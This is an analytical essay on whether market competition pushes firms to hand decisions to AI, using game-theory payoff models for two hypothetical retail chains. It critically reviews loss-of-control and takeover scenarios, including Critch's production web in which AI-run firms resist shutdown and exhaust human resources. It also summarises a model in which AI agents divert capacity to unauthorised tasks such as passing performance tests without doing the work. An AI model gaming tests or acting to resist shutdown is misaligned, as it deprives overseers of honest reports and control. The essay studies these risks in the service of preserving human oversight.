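# Why competing firms hand decisions to AI, and whether they would rather keep human control

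## How competition could take company decisions out of human hands

Companies have long used software to inform their decisions, and a growing number now delegate some of those decisions to artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system may set prices, order stock or schedule staff without a person making or approving each decision. Firms delegate because the system is faster than their employees, cheaper, or better at the job.

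Some AI risk researchers think competition could push firms to delegate many more decisions to AI than they would like. In their account, a firm that delegates early takes customers from its rivals, and the rivals delegate to win those customers back. The market ends up divided much as before, but people inside every firm have less control over what it does. How worrying this is, and what could be done about it, depends partly on what the firms want. They might delegate whatever their rivals did, or only because they expect their rivals to. They might also be content with the result while any harm falls on workers, customers or the public.

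### From advice to delegation

Alder, a hypothetical chain of hardware shops, sells 20,000 products. Every week, somebody at Alder has to set a price for each product and decide how much to order. Alder can use AI for this work in four ways.

| Step | What happens to a price or a stock order | Alder's move |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The system makes suggestions, and a manager decides | Keep |
| Approval | The system fills in every price and order, and nothing takes effect until a manager agrees | Keep |
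| Override | The system acts at once, and a manager can stop or reverse what it does | Delegate |
| Acting alone | The system acts, and no manager steps in case by case | Delegate |

For each decision it makes, such as setting prices or ordering stock, the firm Alder can choose either Keep or Delegate.

Human oversight is the practical ability of people in a firm to understand, stop and reverse its decisions. A firm can lose it without formally delegating anything. Suppose Alder asks two employees to approve all 20,000 prices each week. They have 80 working hours between them, or about 14 seconds per price. They might catch a misplaced decimal point, but they could hardly judge whether a price was wise. But a manager who can only override the system may have plenty of oversight if she knows how it works and has colleagues who can still set prices by hand.

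Ladders of this kind are older than modern AI. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. A recent ladder, in Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), sorts AI agents (systems that carry out tasks rather than only answering questions) by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In this scheme, an "approver" signs off only on consequential actions, or helps when the agent gets stuck. If Alder's manager sees only the orders above £10,000, she is an approver, and Alder has delegated every order below that sum. An "observer" can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

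Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. A very capable agent can still ask for approval before each action. Better AI therefore does not automatically mean less human control. The argument about competition depends on what would push firms towards Delegate when they could instead use a capable system that needs human approval.

Retailers are already giving AI more of their work. *AI Agents Get to Work in Retail* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes agents going from recommending products to managing inventory and completing purchases. *Retailers bet on AI for supply chain, 'smart' shopping* (Gross, 2026) reports that retailers told investors on their second-quarter earnings calls that they were using AI to overhaul their supply chains. However, "managing inventory" could mean that a person approves the agent's decisions, that a person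 can override them, or that the agent acts alone, and these arrangements differ greatly in how much control people keep.

### Running to stay in place

The best-known source of the idea that everyone in a contest can improve without anyone getting ahead is evolutionary biology. In 1973 Leigh Van Valen published a paper on how long groups of related organisms last in the fossil record. He found that within a major group, an old genus was about as likely to die out as a new one, although the rate differed from one group to another, as the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* explains.

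Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*, writes the pattern as exponential decay, N(t) = N₀e^(−λt), where N₀ is the initial number of species, N(t) is the number left after t million years, and λ is a constant rate of extinction. Half the species are extinct after (ln 2)/λ million years. If λ were 0.1, half would be extinct after about seven million years, and half of the remainder after another seven million, however long the survivors had already had to adapt.

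Van Valen argued that species adapt without improving their odds of survival because their neighbours adapt too. When prey become faster or harder to see, only the quicker and sharper-eyed predators eat, and the prey are soon under as much pressure as before. He named this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". *The Red Queen Principle* (Heylighen, 1993) gives the example of a forest, where a tree that outgrows its neighbours gets more light. Once they have all grown, each gets the same light as at the start but has a taller trunk to maintain.

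Economists and sociologists took up the idea. In business, a Red Queen race is a contest in which each firm must keep improving to hold its place because its rivals improve too. A firm under pressure from a rival looks for ways to do better, and what it learns makes it a stronger competitor. The rival then has to learn in turn, which puts the first firm under pressure again. Failure rates among Illinois banks fit this pattern. Recent experience of competition helped a bank survive, but lessons from the distant past could leave it relying on outdated skills.

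Biologists still argue over how much of evolution works like this, and some give more weight to climate and geology, especially over long periods. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, modelled a simple game among three species and found that all three kept adapting in only a very small minority of possible outcomes. Their model can't tell us how retailers behave, but it is a good reason not to assume that every competition turns into a race. Unlike trees, firms can watch one another and make agreements, and they live under laws that people can change.

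### The argument, applied to two shops

Suppose Alder has one rival, Birch, and each has half the hardware sales in a region. Alder's managers let an AI system change prices and reorder stock by itself. When Birch cuts the price of paint, the system responds within minutes, while Alder's pricing team used to take a week. The system also costs less than the team did, and Alder's shelves are empty less often. Some shoppers switch to Alder, and its share rises to 55 per cent. Birch's managers may have had misgivings about such systems, but they buy one, and the two chains return to half each. Neither goes back to having people set prices at a weekly meeting, because the pricing teams have left, prices now change too often for a team to follow, and whichever chain slowed down first would give the other an advantage.

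The figures are invented, and any step of the argument can fail. Its first claim, that AI decides faster or more cheaply, is often true. But measuring the gain from delegation requires comparing Alder using AI with a person approving each decision to Alder using the same AI without that approval. If Alder gets most of the benefit with a person approving decisions, then most of the apparent gain from delegation comes from using AI, and Alder could have had it while keeping control. Faster decisions also have to win customers, and a shopper who buys a drill every ten years may not notice that drill prices now change hourly.

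The next claim, that the gain disappears, is true of market share, because rivals win back the sales they lost when they make the same move. But both chains still keep the money saved on the pricing team, or pass some of it on to shoppers, so they may end up better off than they began even with unchanged market shares. What sort of race this is depends on how those lasting savings compare with whatever the firms lose by giving up control. The final claim, that oversight does not come back, has less to do with rivalry than with what happens inside a firm after its experienced people leave.

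### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch told a story in which companies across a whole economy hand decisions to AI. Technology companies start selling "management assistant" software that reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them and even settle conflicts between colleagues. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Companies that hold back from using it begin to fall behind.

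The most automated companies close deals fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. In time they form what Critch calls a production web, a network of firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing that needs nothing from companies outside it. Software and robots replace almost all human workers. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely placate them. By the time everyone is certain that the companies' objectives are at odds with human survival, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. The companies then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need, and humanity dies out.

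Critch then varies the story. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the new companies, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract business, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Each version ends the same way. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" because it tends to reach the same result whichever participant takes which step. He likens the competitive pressure that keeps it on course to a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations. If Alder refuses to delegate, Birch grows at Alder's expense, and the share of decisions made by humans still falls.

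Critch therefore thinks that fixing one AI system or one company will not be enough. He would also lower the competitive pressure and build more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another, though he admits that nobody has worked out what a "tolerable level" of pressure would be. He sees a race to the bottom as only one possible outcome, and points to policy research on industries where competition raised standards.

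Critch wrote all three endings, which weakens the demonstration. Their agreement shows that the idea is coherent, but not that an economy would behave this way. The story depends on an early sentence in which companies that hold back begin to fall behind, and Critch does not estimate how far behind they would fall, or how soon. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, disputed the story in a reply that bears on this point.

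Critch compares an agent-agnostic process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them is distracted, she will catch up with the rest, so the walk is robust. Yet it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one member to leave it. That is true of friends because each mainly wants to be where the others are. The production web story leaves open whether it is also true of companies.

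### Hendrycks, Kulveit and the firms that fall behind

Dan Hendrycks, director of the research organisation Center for AI Safety, has argued several times that competition will push firms to hand decisions to AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he tells a story, which he labels speculative, in which people at first check an AI system's work carefully. After months or years of finding nothing to correct, firms drop the checks to save effort. They then give the systems vaguer instructions, such as "plan a new marketing campaign", along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist lose out to those that go along. Hendrycks explains this through natural selection, which operates wherever individuals vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates, and he argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions.

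In this version, the checks lapse because nothing has gone wrong, which could also happen in a firm with no rivals. Competition may speed this up, but a monopolist that wants to save money would drop the checks too. Blaming competition for the lost oversight requires separating its effect from the effect of having had no problems, and this account doesn't do that.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that a company that refuses AI would fare like a clothing maker that kept its manual looms while others bought industrial ones. Its historical cases are the Ford Pinto, which Ford planned to design and build in only 25 months and which had a fuel tank that could explode in rear-end collisions; the two crashes of a hastily updated Boeing airliner, which killed 346 people; and the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, which had cut spending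 on maintenance and training. These cases are sound evidence that competition and cost-cutting can weaken safety, but in none of them did a firm hand its own management decisions to a machine. The loom comparison shows that a firm may need the new machine, but a mill owner could buy power looms and still decide what to weave, so it doesn't show that the firm must also give up control of its decisions.

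Hendrycks returned to the subject in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper is mostly about rivalry between states, but a short passage on the "erosion of control" describes what could happen after companies adopt AI. Once AI-run operations set the pace of business, a firm needs still more AI just to keep up, which is a Red Queen race. The systems start with emails and administrative chores and end up supervising departments and supply chains, while people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Eventually, switching the systems off would be like switching off the power grid. The passage contains no data on any of these steps, and its claim that replacing human managers comes to seem inevitable is a forecast.

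*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Its section on the economy predicts that companies which maintain strict human oversight "would likely find themselves at a significant competitive disadvantage", possibly to the point where they could no longer compete. Of the works discussed here, it is the most carefully worded and comes closest to the relevant comparison, between firms that keep strict oversight and firms willing to give up control. But this is still a prediction, and the figures the paper cites elsewhere do not show what a firm would lose by keeping oversight. They describe how much the economy depends on people today, for instance that labour receives around 60 per cent of American national income.

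Some of the other incentives that Kulveit and colleagues list don't depend on competition. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also brings payroll taxes and labour rules that don't apply to AI systems. The incentive most relevant to oversight is what they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the human skill before AI can do it. If Alder hires no junior buyers this year because it expects software to do the buying in three years, it will have fewer people able to check that software when it arrives, even if Birch does nothing.

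### Two games that can end the same way

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has names for the situations these papers describe. A dominant strategy is a move that is best for a player whatever the others do. Wearing a seat belt is one, because it protects the driver whether other drivers are careful or reckless. A Nash equilibrium is a set of moves from which no player gains by changing only its own move. If everyone in a country drives on the left, no driver gains by switching to the right, and the reverse is also true. A game can therefore have more than one equilibrium, and which one people settle into may depend on what they expect each other to do.

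In a prisoner's dilemma, each player has a dominant strategy, one that is best for them whatever the others do, but when everyone follows it, all do worse than if all had held back. This can happen to spectators at a football match. Standing gives a person a better view if the rows in front are sitting, and is the only way to see anything if they are standing. So everyone stands, and they see no better than when they were all seated but are less comfortable.

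In a stag hunt, also called an assurance game, each player prefers to hold back if the others do, but not otherwise. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Friends at dinner can face the same situation with their phones. Each would rather talk than scroll if the others are talking, but if the others are all looking at their screens, there is nobody to talk to. Everyone putting their phones away and everyone using them are both equilibria, but the friends prefer the first.

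Suppose Birch promises to keep people in charge of its prices, and Alder believes it. In a prisoner's dilemma, Alder still delegates to AI to win the extra customers, but in a stag hunt the promise removes its reason to delegate. Without the promise, either game can end with AI setting prices at both chains, and in either case the managers could truthfully say that they would have been worse off as the only ones holding back. The number of firms that have delegated therefore doesn't show which game they are in.

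Critch, Hendrycks and Kulveit all say in some form that firms with strict oversight fall behind, but this does not show which of the two games firms are playing. In both games, a firm that plays Keep while its rivals play Delegate falls behind. A calculation that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders making in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* has the same limitation. The leaders accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their AI weapons because holding back would mean a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. The 99 per cent figure makes sense only if the enemy goes ahead, and the calculation does not cover what the leaders would do if the enemy held back.

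A story in the same work comes closer to filling it in. Its generals reluctantly hand control of retaliation to AI. They would prefer that every country automated less, but they do not trust their adversaries to refrain. The preference alone would fit either game, since players in a prisoner's dilemma also wish that everyone had held back. The distrust suggests a stag hunt, because it implies that the generals would hold back if they could trust the other side. The story is fiction, though, and about armies. A retailer that delegates its stock orders may feel no reluctance, and if it prefers delegation everywhere to oversight everywhere, it is in neither game. For firms that do value their control, the difference between the two games is whether a firm would keep human control if it knew that its rivals would.

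## When delegation is a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or neither

If Birch kept people in charge of its prices, Alder's decision to do the same would depend on how much delegation saves, what could go wrong, and how many customers would change shops. A small model with invented numbers can combine these factors to illustrate which facts about a market would settle the question.

### Two firms and five quantities

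Alder and Birch each choose Keep or Delegate once, without knowing the other's choice. If both keep human oversight, each gets a payoff of 0, and every other payoff is a gain or loss relative to that.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example at Alder |
|---|---|---|
| *g*, the efficiency gain | What a firm saves or earns by delegating, whatever its rival does | A smaller pricing team, fewer empty shelves |
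| *r*, the risk cost | What a firm's own delegation costs it in mistakes and lost control | The system orders 9,000 lawnmowers in November |
| *h*, the harm | What each delegating firm costs both firms | Erratic prices at one chain make shoppers distrust both |
| *w*, the win | What a firm gains from its rival by delegating alone | Shoppers arrive from Birch |
| *l*, the loss | What a firm loses by being the only one to keep oversight | Shoppers leave for Birch |

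A firm that delegates alone gets *g* + *w* − *r* − *h*. Its rival, which keeps oversight, gets −*l* − *h* because it loses business and suffers the harm the delegating firm causes. If both delegate, each gets *g* − *r* − 2*h*. Neither has an edge, so *w* and *l* drop out, and each suffers the harm caused by both firms.

If Birch keeps control, Alder gets 0 by keeping it too and *g* + *w* − *r* − *h* by delegating, so it does better to delegate if *w* is larger than *r* + *h* − *g*. If Birch delegates, Alder suffers Birch's harm whatever it does. That harm therefore doesn't affect the comparison, and Alder does better to delegate if *l* is larger than *r* + *h* − *g*. The expression *r* + *h* − *g* is the net cost of delegation to Alder before any customers move. Which game the firms are playing depends on how *w* and *l* compare with this net cost.

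Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players*, call the two temptations greed and fear. Greed is an incentive to defect when the other player cooperates, which exists here if *w* exceeds the net cost. Fear is an incentive to defect when the other player defects, which exists here if *l* exceeds the net cost. A prisoner's dilemma has both, a stag hunt has only fear, and chicken, also called the snowdrift game, has only greed.

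In each row below, *r* is 3 and *h* is 1.

| *g* | *w* | *l* | Delegates alone | Keeps alone | Both delegate | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | −5 | −3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | −1 | −5 | −3 | Stag hunt |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −3 | Chicken |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −3 | None: each firm keeps |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | −5 | 3 | None: both firms prefer delegation |

### The same two shops in different games

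When *g* is 2, the net cost is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. With *w* and *l* both at 4, Alder is better off by 2 if it delegates, whatever Birch does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if Birch keeps control, and −3 instead of −5 if Birch delegates. Birch faces the same payoffs, so both delegate and each gets −3, although each would have got 0 if both had kept control.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of its payoffs, T > R > P > S. Both players get R if they both hold back and P if neither does. If only one holds back, that player gets S and the other gets T. Alder's payoffs fit this order (2 > 0 > −3 > −5). A firm can see from its own payoffs alone that it should delegate, so Alder would gain nothing from learning more about Birch's intentions.

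Now let *w* fall to 1 while *l* stays at 4. If Birch keeps oversight, Alder does too, because delegating alone gives −1 and keeping oversight gives 0. If Birch delegates, Alder still delegates too, because −3 is better than −5. R is now the highest payoff and S the lowest, which makes the game a stag hunt. It has two Nash equilibria, one with people in charge at both chains and one with AI in charge at both.

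Alder's choice now depends on what it expects Birch to do. Let *p* be the probability that Birch keeps human control. Keeping control gives Alder −5(1 − *p*) on average, and delegating gives −*p* − 3(1 − *p*). Keeping is better when 3*p* is more than 2, so Alder keeps control only if it thinks the chance that Birch will too is more than two-thirds. If each chain thinks the other is equally likely to keep or delegate, both delegate, although both would be better off if both kept control.

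In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) describes hunters in the same position. In his example, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, hunting stag together is worth 4 to each hunter, and hunting stag alone is worth nothing. A hunter who thinks his partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare can expect only 2 from hunting stag, so he hunts hare. Skyrms concludes that rational players can reach the better outcome but need some trust to do so.

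In general, the threshold is *l* minus the net cost, divided by *l* minus *w*. It is quite sensitive to how risky a firm thinks delegation is. If *r* were 4 instead of 3, a one-third chance that Birch would keep oversight would be enough for Alder to keep it too, so Alder would do so even with no idea what Birch would do. If Alder's managers put *r* at 2, they would have to be certain that Birch would keep oversight. Two chains that trust each other a good deal could therefore still delegate if both underestimated the risk.

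When *g* is 8, delegation is again the better move whatever the rival does, but the firms have no reason to regret it because mutual delegation gives each of them 3. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats handing decisions to AI mostly as a loss. An online commentary, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that it could be a very good outcome, because people are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent, and an AI system that shared their goals might handle hard problems better and even increase their control over events. In the model, this means that *g* is large and *r* is small. With the other quantities as in the first row, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma if *g* is between 0 and 5, and they prefer mutual delegation if it is above 5.

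In a game of chicken, the first chain to let AI set its prices gains, and the other then does better to keep people setting its own. This could happen in a town where many shoppers want quick, low prices but a loyal minority wants a manager who will honour last week's quote.

In the fourth row, where *w* and *l* are both 1, a chain that keeps oversight alone gets −2 and its delegating rival gets −1. The first chain falls behind, as Critch, Hendrycks and Kulveit predict, but its rival loses money too, and neither chain has any reason to delegate. Showing that firms will race therefore requires comparing a firm's payoff from delegating with what the same firm would have got by keeping oversight, not just with its rival's payoff.

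### Why the laggard might lose more than the leader wins

At first sight, *w* and *l* seem equal, because every shopper who leaves Birch goes to Alder. If they are, both are above the net cost or both are below it, so Birch's move never changes Alder's best reply, and there can be no stag hunt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of this kind of game. Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each must decide whether to hand theirs over. Keeping his own cap is worth the same to Bill whether or not Rose gives him hers. In such exchange games T + S equals P + R, which also holds for the first row of the table, where 2 − 5 = 0 − 3.

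A stag hunt therefore requires a net cost greater than *w* but less than *l*. For *l* to exceed *w*, something must hurt the lagging firm more than it helps its rival, or take away part of what a lone delegator wins.

Alder's trading partners might come to work at machine speed. A paint supplier might close its telephone desk and confirm orders only with systems that answer within seconds. If Alder still has a person approving each order, it has to pay an agent to deal with the supplier, and none of that money goes to Birch. Investors could have a similar effect. If lenders decide that a retailer without AI-run operations has no future, Alder's interest rate goes up, but Birch's needn't go down. Adding 3 to the laggard's loss for reasons like these turns the fourth row, in which nobody had a reason to delegate, into the stag hunt in the second row, where fear of being last can drive the chains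 to delegate.

Sharing the blame can produce the same stag hunt by reducing the gain from going first. A manager whose AI system fails looks reckless if no other chain uses one, but unlucky if every chain does. If going first adds 3 in blame, a win of 4 is worth only 1, and the prisoner's dilemma in the first row becomes a stag hunt. The added blame makes human control easier to keep, because neither chain wants to go first. Knowing that *l* exceeds *w* therefore isn't enough to tell whether the market has become more or less dangerous, because that depends on which of the two changed.

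Investment firms may already be subject to some of these pressures. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) models institutions choosing between AI and human-driven strategies. In what it calls a Red Queen equilibrium, an institution on the margin of adopting AI gains nothing from it but would lose by giving it up, because of career concerns or because human processes are slower in a market full of AI. This loss is a good candidate for a large *l*. Trading profits in the same model have the opposite effect. AI systems tend to pick up the same signals, so the advantage of using one shrinks as more institutions do, which is closer to chicken than to a stag hunt. Career concerns and the slowness of human processes have to outweigh this effect, and the paper assumes that they can but doesn't measure either.

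Firms that keep oversight may also be able to find one another. Skyrms and Robin Pemantle studied a small group whose members were more likely to return to partners with whom they had done well. Stag hunters learned to meet other stag hunters. If members changed partners faster than they changed strategies, and occasionally copied whoever was doing best, the hare hunters gradually became stag hunters. Similarly, Alder might find enough suppliers who still answer the telephone. This works less well if a popular drill has only one maker and that maker has closed its telephone desk.

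#### Harm that one firm can cause alone

The conclusion that a stag hunt needs *l* to exceed *w* also depends on harm adding up, so that two delegating firms do twice the harm of one. Sometimes one firm is enough to do all the harm. For example, a single scandal over AI pricing might bring a costly new law down on every hardware chain, while a second scandal would change nothing. If the law costs each chain 4, *g* is 2, *r* is 3, and *w* and *l* are both 4, then a lone delegator gets −1, a lone keeper gets −8, and if both delegate each gets −5. This is a stag hunt even though *w* equals *l*. If Birch keeps control, Alder can avoid the law by keeping control too, but once Birch has delegated, Alder can no longer prevent it.

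*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes this kind of harm in a model of two countries racing to build AI that can do most of the thinking that people do. The winner gets A and the loser gets B. If either country speeds up, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A cautious country facing a hasty rival has a probability *x*, below one half, of winning. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) is greater than *c*. If it is smaller, mutual caution and mutual haste are both equilibria. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and *x* is a quarter. Speeding up while the rival is cautious then gains a country 2 before subtracting *c*, so it will hold back only if it believes *c* is greater than 2 and trusts its rival to do the same.

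Abraham and colleagues point out that the game would change if a second country's haste raised the danger further. For Alder and Birch, whether a second chain adds to the danger depends on the kind of harm. One chain's delegation may be enough to bring about a law or a collapse in public trust, but damage to suppliers and pricing mistakes probably grow with every chain that delegates.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that racing ahead in AI development is the dominant strategy because first movers gain enormously from network effects, data and talent, while those who hold back as others accelerate face obsolescence. Obsolescence makes *l* large, but a large *l* fits a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma. The case for a prisoner's dilemma therefore rests on the first-mover gains. Such gains are plausible for a company that builds AI systems, but much less plausible for a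 hardware chain that buys its pricing software from a supplier who will sell it to Birch next month.

### Who bears the harm

So far, the two chains have borne the full cost when something goes wrong. In practice, they could pass much of it on. In the prisoner's dilemma, each chain gets −3 when both delegate. Suppose that two of the three units of each chain's risk cost fall instead on shoppers whom the system overcharges and staff whose shifts it schedules badly, and that the public bears all of *h*. The firms are left with *r* = 1 and *h* = 0, so mutual delegation gives each of them 2 − 1 = 1, while outsiders lose 8. Society's total loss is still 6, but the chains no longer face a dilemma because both now prefer delegation.

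In this case, a promise from Birch would not persuade Alder to keep people in charge, and neither chain would want an agreement to hold back. Warning managers that they are harming themselves would not do much good either, because they aren't. The harm is an externality, meaning that the firms don't take it into account when they decide. Some of the benefits are external too, since shoppers gain if the chains pass on their savings in lower prices. One would have to count those as well before concluding that society loses.

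Firms can leave harm out of their decisions even when it falls on them. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models this in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing the work behind it. A common loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely as the agents divert more capacity across the economy. Workers and owners lose the same fraction of their income. But each firm is too small to affect the probability of this loss, so investors treat that probability as fixed when they decide how much AI capacity to install.

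In Pinter's one-sector economy, under certain conditions, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity makes people better off. With two sectors, the result can reverse. In one numerical example, more AI capacity in the making of devices leaves software relatively scarce, and the higher price of software leads the agents in that sector to do more useful work, so total diversion falls. A firm's delegation can therefore affect others through prices as well as through accidents, and it is not obvious whether the effect is good or bad. Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible values and found that, on their central estimates, the common risk added little to diversion. Those estimates are guesses by the kind of system under study, so they are weak evidence.

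Delegation may even benefit those who don't delegate. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports a multi-party negotiation experiment. In the games where people could hand their bargaining to an AI delegate, those who used it gained 0.201 on average, and those who bargained without help gained 0.218. In the model's terms, the people who kept control had no reason to fear delegation by others. But a negotiation can leave everyone better off, because the delegate may find trades that people had missed. Two chains competing for the same shopper are in a different position, so the result may not apply to them.

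### Who makes the choice

The people who make a firm's decisions have different payoffs from its owners. Suppose that *w* and *l* are both 1 for Alder's shareholders, so they do best to keep oversight whatever Birch does. Alder's chief executive, however, expects to lose her job if Birch delegates and she doesn't, and she puts that loss at 3. This raises her *l* to 4, which puts her in a stag hunt even though her shareholders are not in a race. If Birch's chief executive is in the same position and neither trusts the other to keep oversight, both chains delegate. Each chain's owners then get −3, although either group would have done better if their chain alone had kept oversight.

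An investor with equal stakes in both chains gains nothing when one takes market share from the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the chains' combined payoff is 0 if both keep control, −3 if one delegates and −6 if both do. She would therefore want both to keep control, even though each chain individually does better by delegating. With *g* at 8, she would want both to delegate. In either case her interest is close to the two firms' joint interest, but she would be no more likely than they are to count the harm to outsiders.

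Managers further down the firm may have reasons to delegate that have nothing to do with rivals. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) suggests that organisations may hand awkward disputes, such as how far to trade safety for speed, to an AI system because it rules out certain options, which turns a political negotiation into a technical output. If Alder's buyers and shop managers argue every week about what to stock, their boss may prefer to let software decide. The paper raises this as a possibility but does not model it.

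Other managers have reasons to keep control. *Choose Your Agent* notes that this can be rational for a professional, who might lose visibility by delegating a high-stakes deal and still have to answer for unchecked errors. So the people who decide may want more or less delegation than the owners do. Which game a firm is in depends on whose payoffs count when it makes the decision.

### What to tell one firm

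The reasons people give for their choices can help show which game they are in. The economist Thomas Schelling's study of such choices, *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, begins with ice hockey. In 1969, shortly after the player Teddy Green suffered a brain injury from a stick, *Newsweek* listed reasons why players still didn't wear helmets. According to the magazine, some were vain, some believed that helmets would put them at a disadvantage, and some feared ridicule from opponents.

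A vain player might leave his helmet off even if everyone else wore one, so he isn't in a dilemma. A player who thinks a helmet slows him down has a reason to go without one whatever the others do, even if he would rather everyone wore one, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A player who fears ridicule would gladly wear one if most of the others did, as in a stag hunt. A spectator who sees all three without helmets can't tell their reasons apart. Alder's managers could likewise want to delegate because it saves money, because they would gain on Birch, or because they dread being the last chain with a pricing team.

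An honest adviser to Alder would first try to estimate *g*, *r*, *w* and *l*, which can't be inferred just from the fact that other firms are delegating. If the estimates implied a prisoner's dilemma that the chains would play only once, the adviser would have to recommend delegating, because keeping control alone would leave Alder 5 worse off and would not stop Birch from delegating. The adviser should add that Alder would gain from an enforceable agreement, a law or anything else that bound both chains to keep control.

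If the chains face the same choice every year, the advice can change. Skyrms shows that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that each chain keeps oversight until the other delegates, then delegates for good, and that after each year there is a 60 per cent chance of another. On average, 1.5 more years will follow the first. A chain that delegates first gains 2 in the first year and loses 3 in each later year, for an expected total of −2.5, compared with 0 if it had kept oversight. With these payoffs, keeping oversight is the better choice whenever the chance of another year is above 40 per cent.

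Alder could then keep people in charge, watch Birch closely, and stay ready to delegate if Birch does. But this depends on Alder noticing quickly when Birch moves, and on Birch's managers thinking the same way. Against a rival that was always going to delegate, Alder would have done better to delegate at the start. So when the choice is repeated, the obstacle to keeping human control is distrust of the rival rather than the temptation to gain an edge over it.

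In a stag hunt, Alder benefits from information about Birch's plans, because it should keep human control if the chance that Birch does so is above two-thirds and delegate if the chance is below that. A promise from Birch may not be enough, because even a chain that plans to delegate has a reason to promise restraint. It gets −1 if its rival keeps control and −3 if its rival also delegates. Alder would learn more from seeing Birch sign five-year contracts with its pricing staff.

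Alder could also go first by visibly committing itself to human oversight in a way that would be expensive to undo. Birch's best reply would then be to keep human control as well, and both would get 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, Birch would respond by delegating, leaving Alder with −5. The adviser therefore has to be fairly sure that *w* is below the net cost before recommending this commitment.

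The two firms' payoffs may differ. Suppose that Alder, the better-known chain, would win 4 by delegating alone, while Birch would win only 1, and everything else is as before. Birch would keep human control if Alder did. But Alder will delegate in any case, so Birch must too, and both end up at −3. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma, because Birch decides by working out what Alder will do. One greedy firm is enough to make a fearful one delegate too, and Birch's managers could truthfully say that they would have preferred to keep people in charge if Alder had.

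Where both firms prefer delegation, Alder should delegate if only its own interests count, but an honest adviser would also say who will bear the consequences of mistakes. In the fourth row, where neither firm has a reason to delegate, Alder should keep its pricing team and need not worry about Birch. In a game of chicken, Alder should delegate if it can do so first, but not if Birch already has.

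Even perfect advice won't get two firms out of a prisoner's dilemma if each is advised separately, because each will be told to delegate. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* makes a related argument about the public. Even if everyone had an AI system that faithfully pursued their interests, those systems might struggle to act together because their users want different things, while one corporation's systems could easily share information and plans. If workers and shoppers bear the harm, they may therefore struggle to organise even with good advice.

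### Many firms and a tipping point

Most markets have more than two firms, and some firms will delegate before others. Let *x* be the share of Alder's rivals that have delegated. A simple assumption is that the competitive advantage of delegating rises linearly from *w*, when no rival has delegated, to *l*, when all have. Alder then delegates when *w* + (*l* − *w*)*x* is greater than the net cost. If *w* is 1, *l* is 4 and the net cost is 2, Alder delegates when *x* is above one third. In a market of 31 identical chains, Alder would keep human control if nine of its 30 rivals had delegated and would delegate if eleven had.

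The tipping point comes when one third of the chains have delegated. If fewer have, those chains would do better to take control back, if they still can; if more have, the rest would do better to delegate too. This follows from the same arithmetic as the belief threshold, since keeping control is the better choice when at least two-thirds of rivals keep it. A many-firm prisoner's dilemma has no tipping point, because delegating is better at every value of *x*. In chicken, with *w* at 4 and *l* at 1, the market settles with two-thirds of the chains delegating and one third keeping control.

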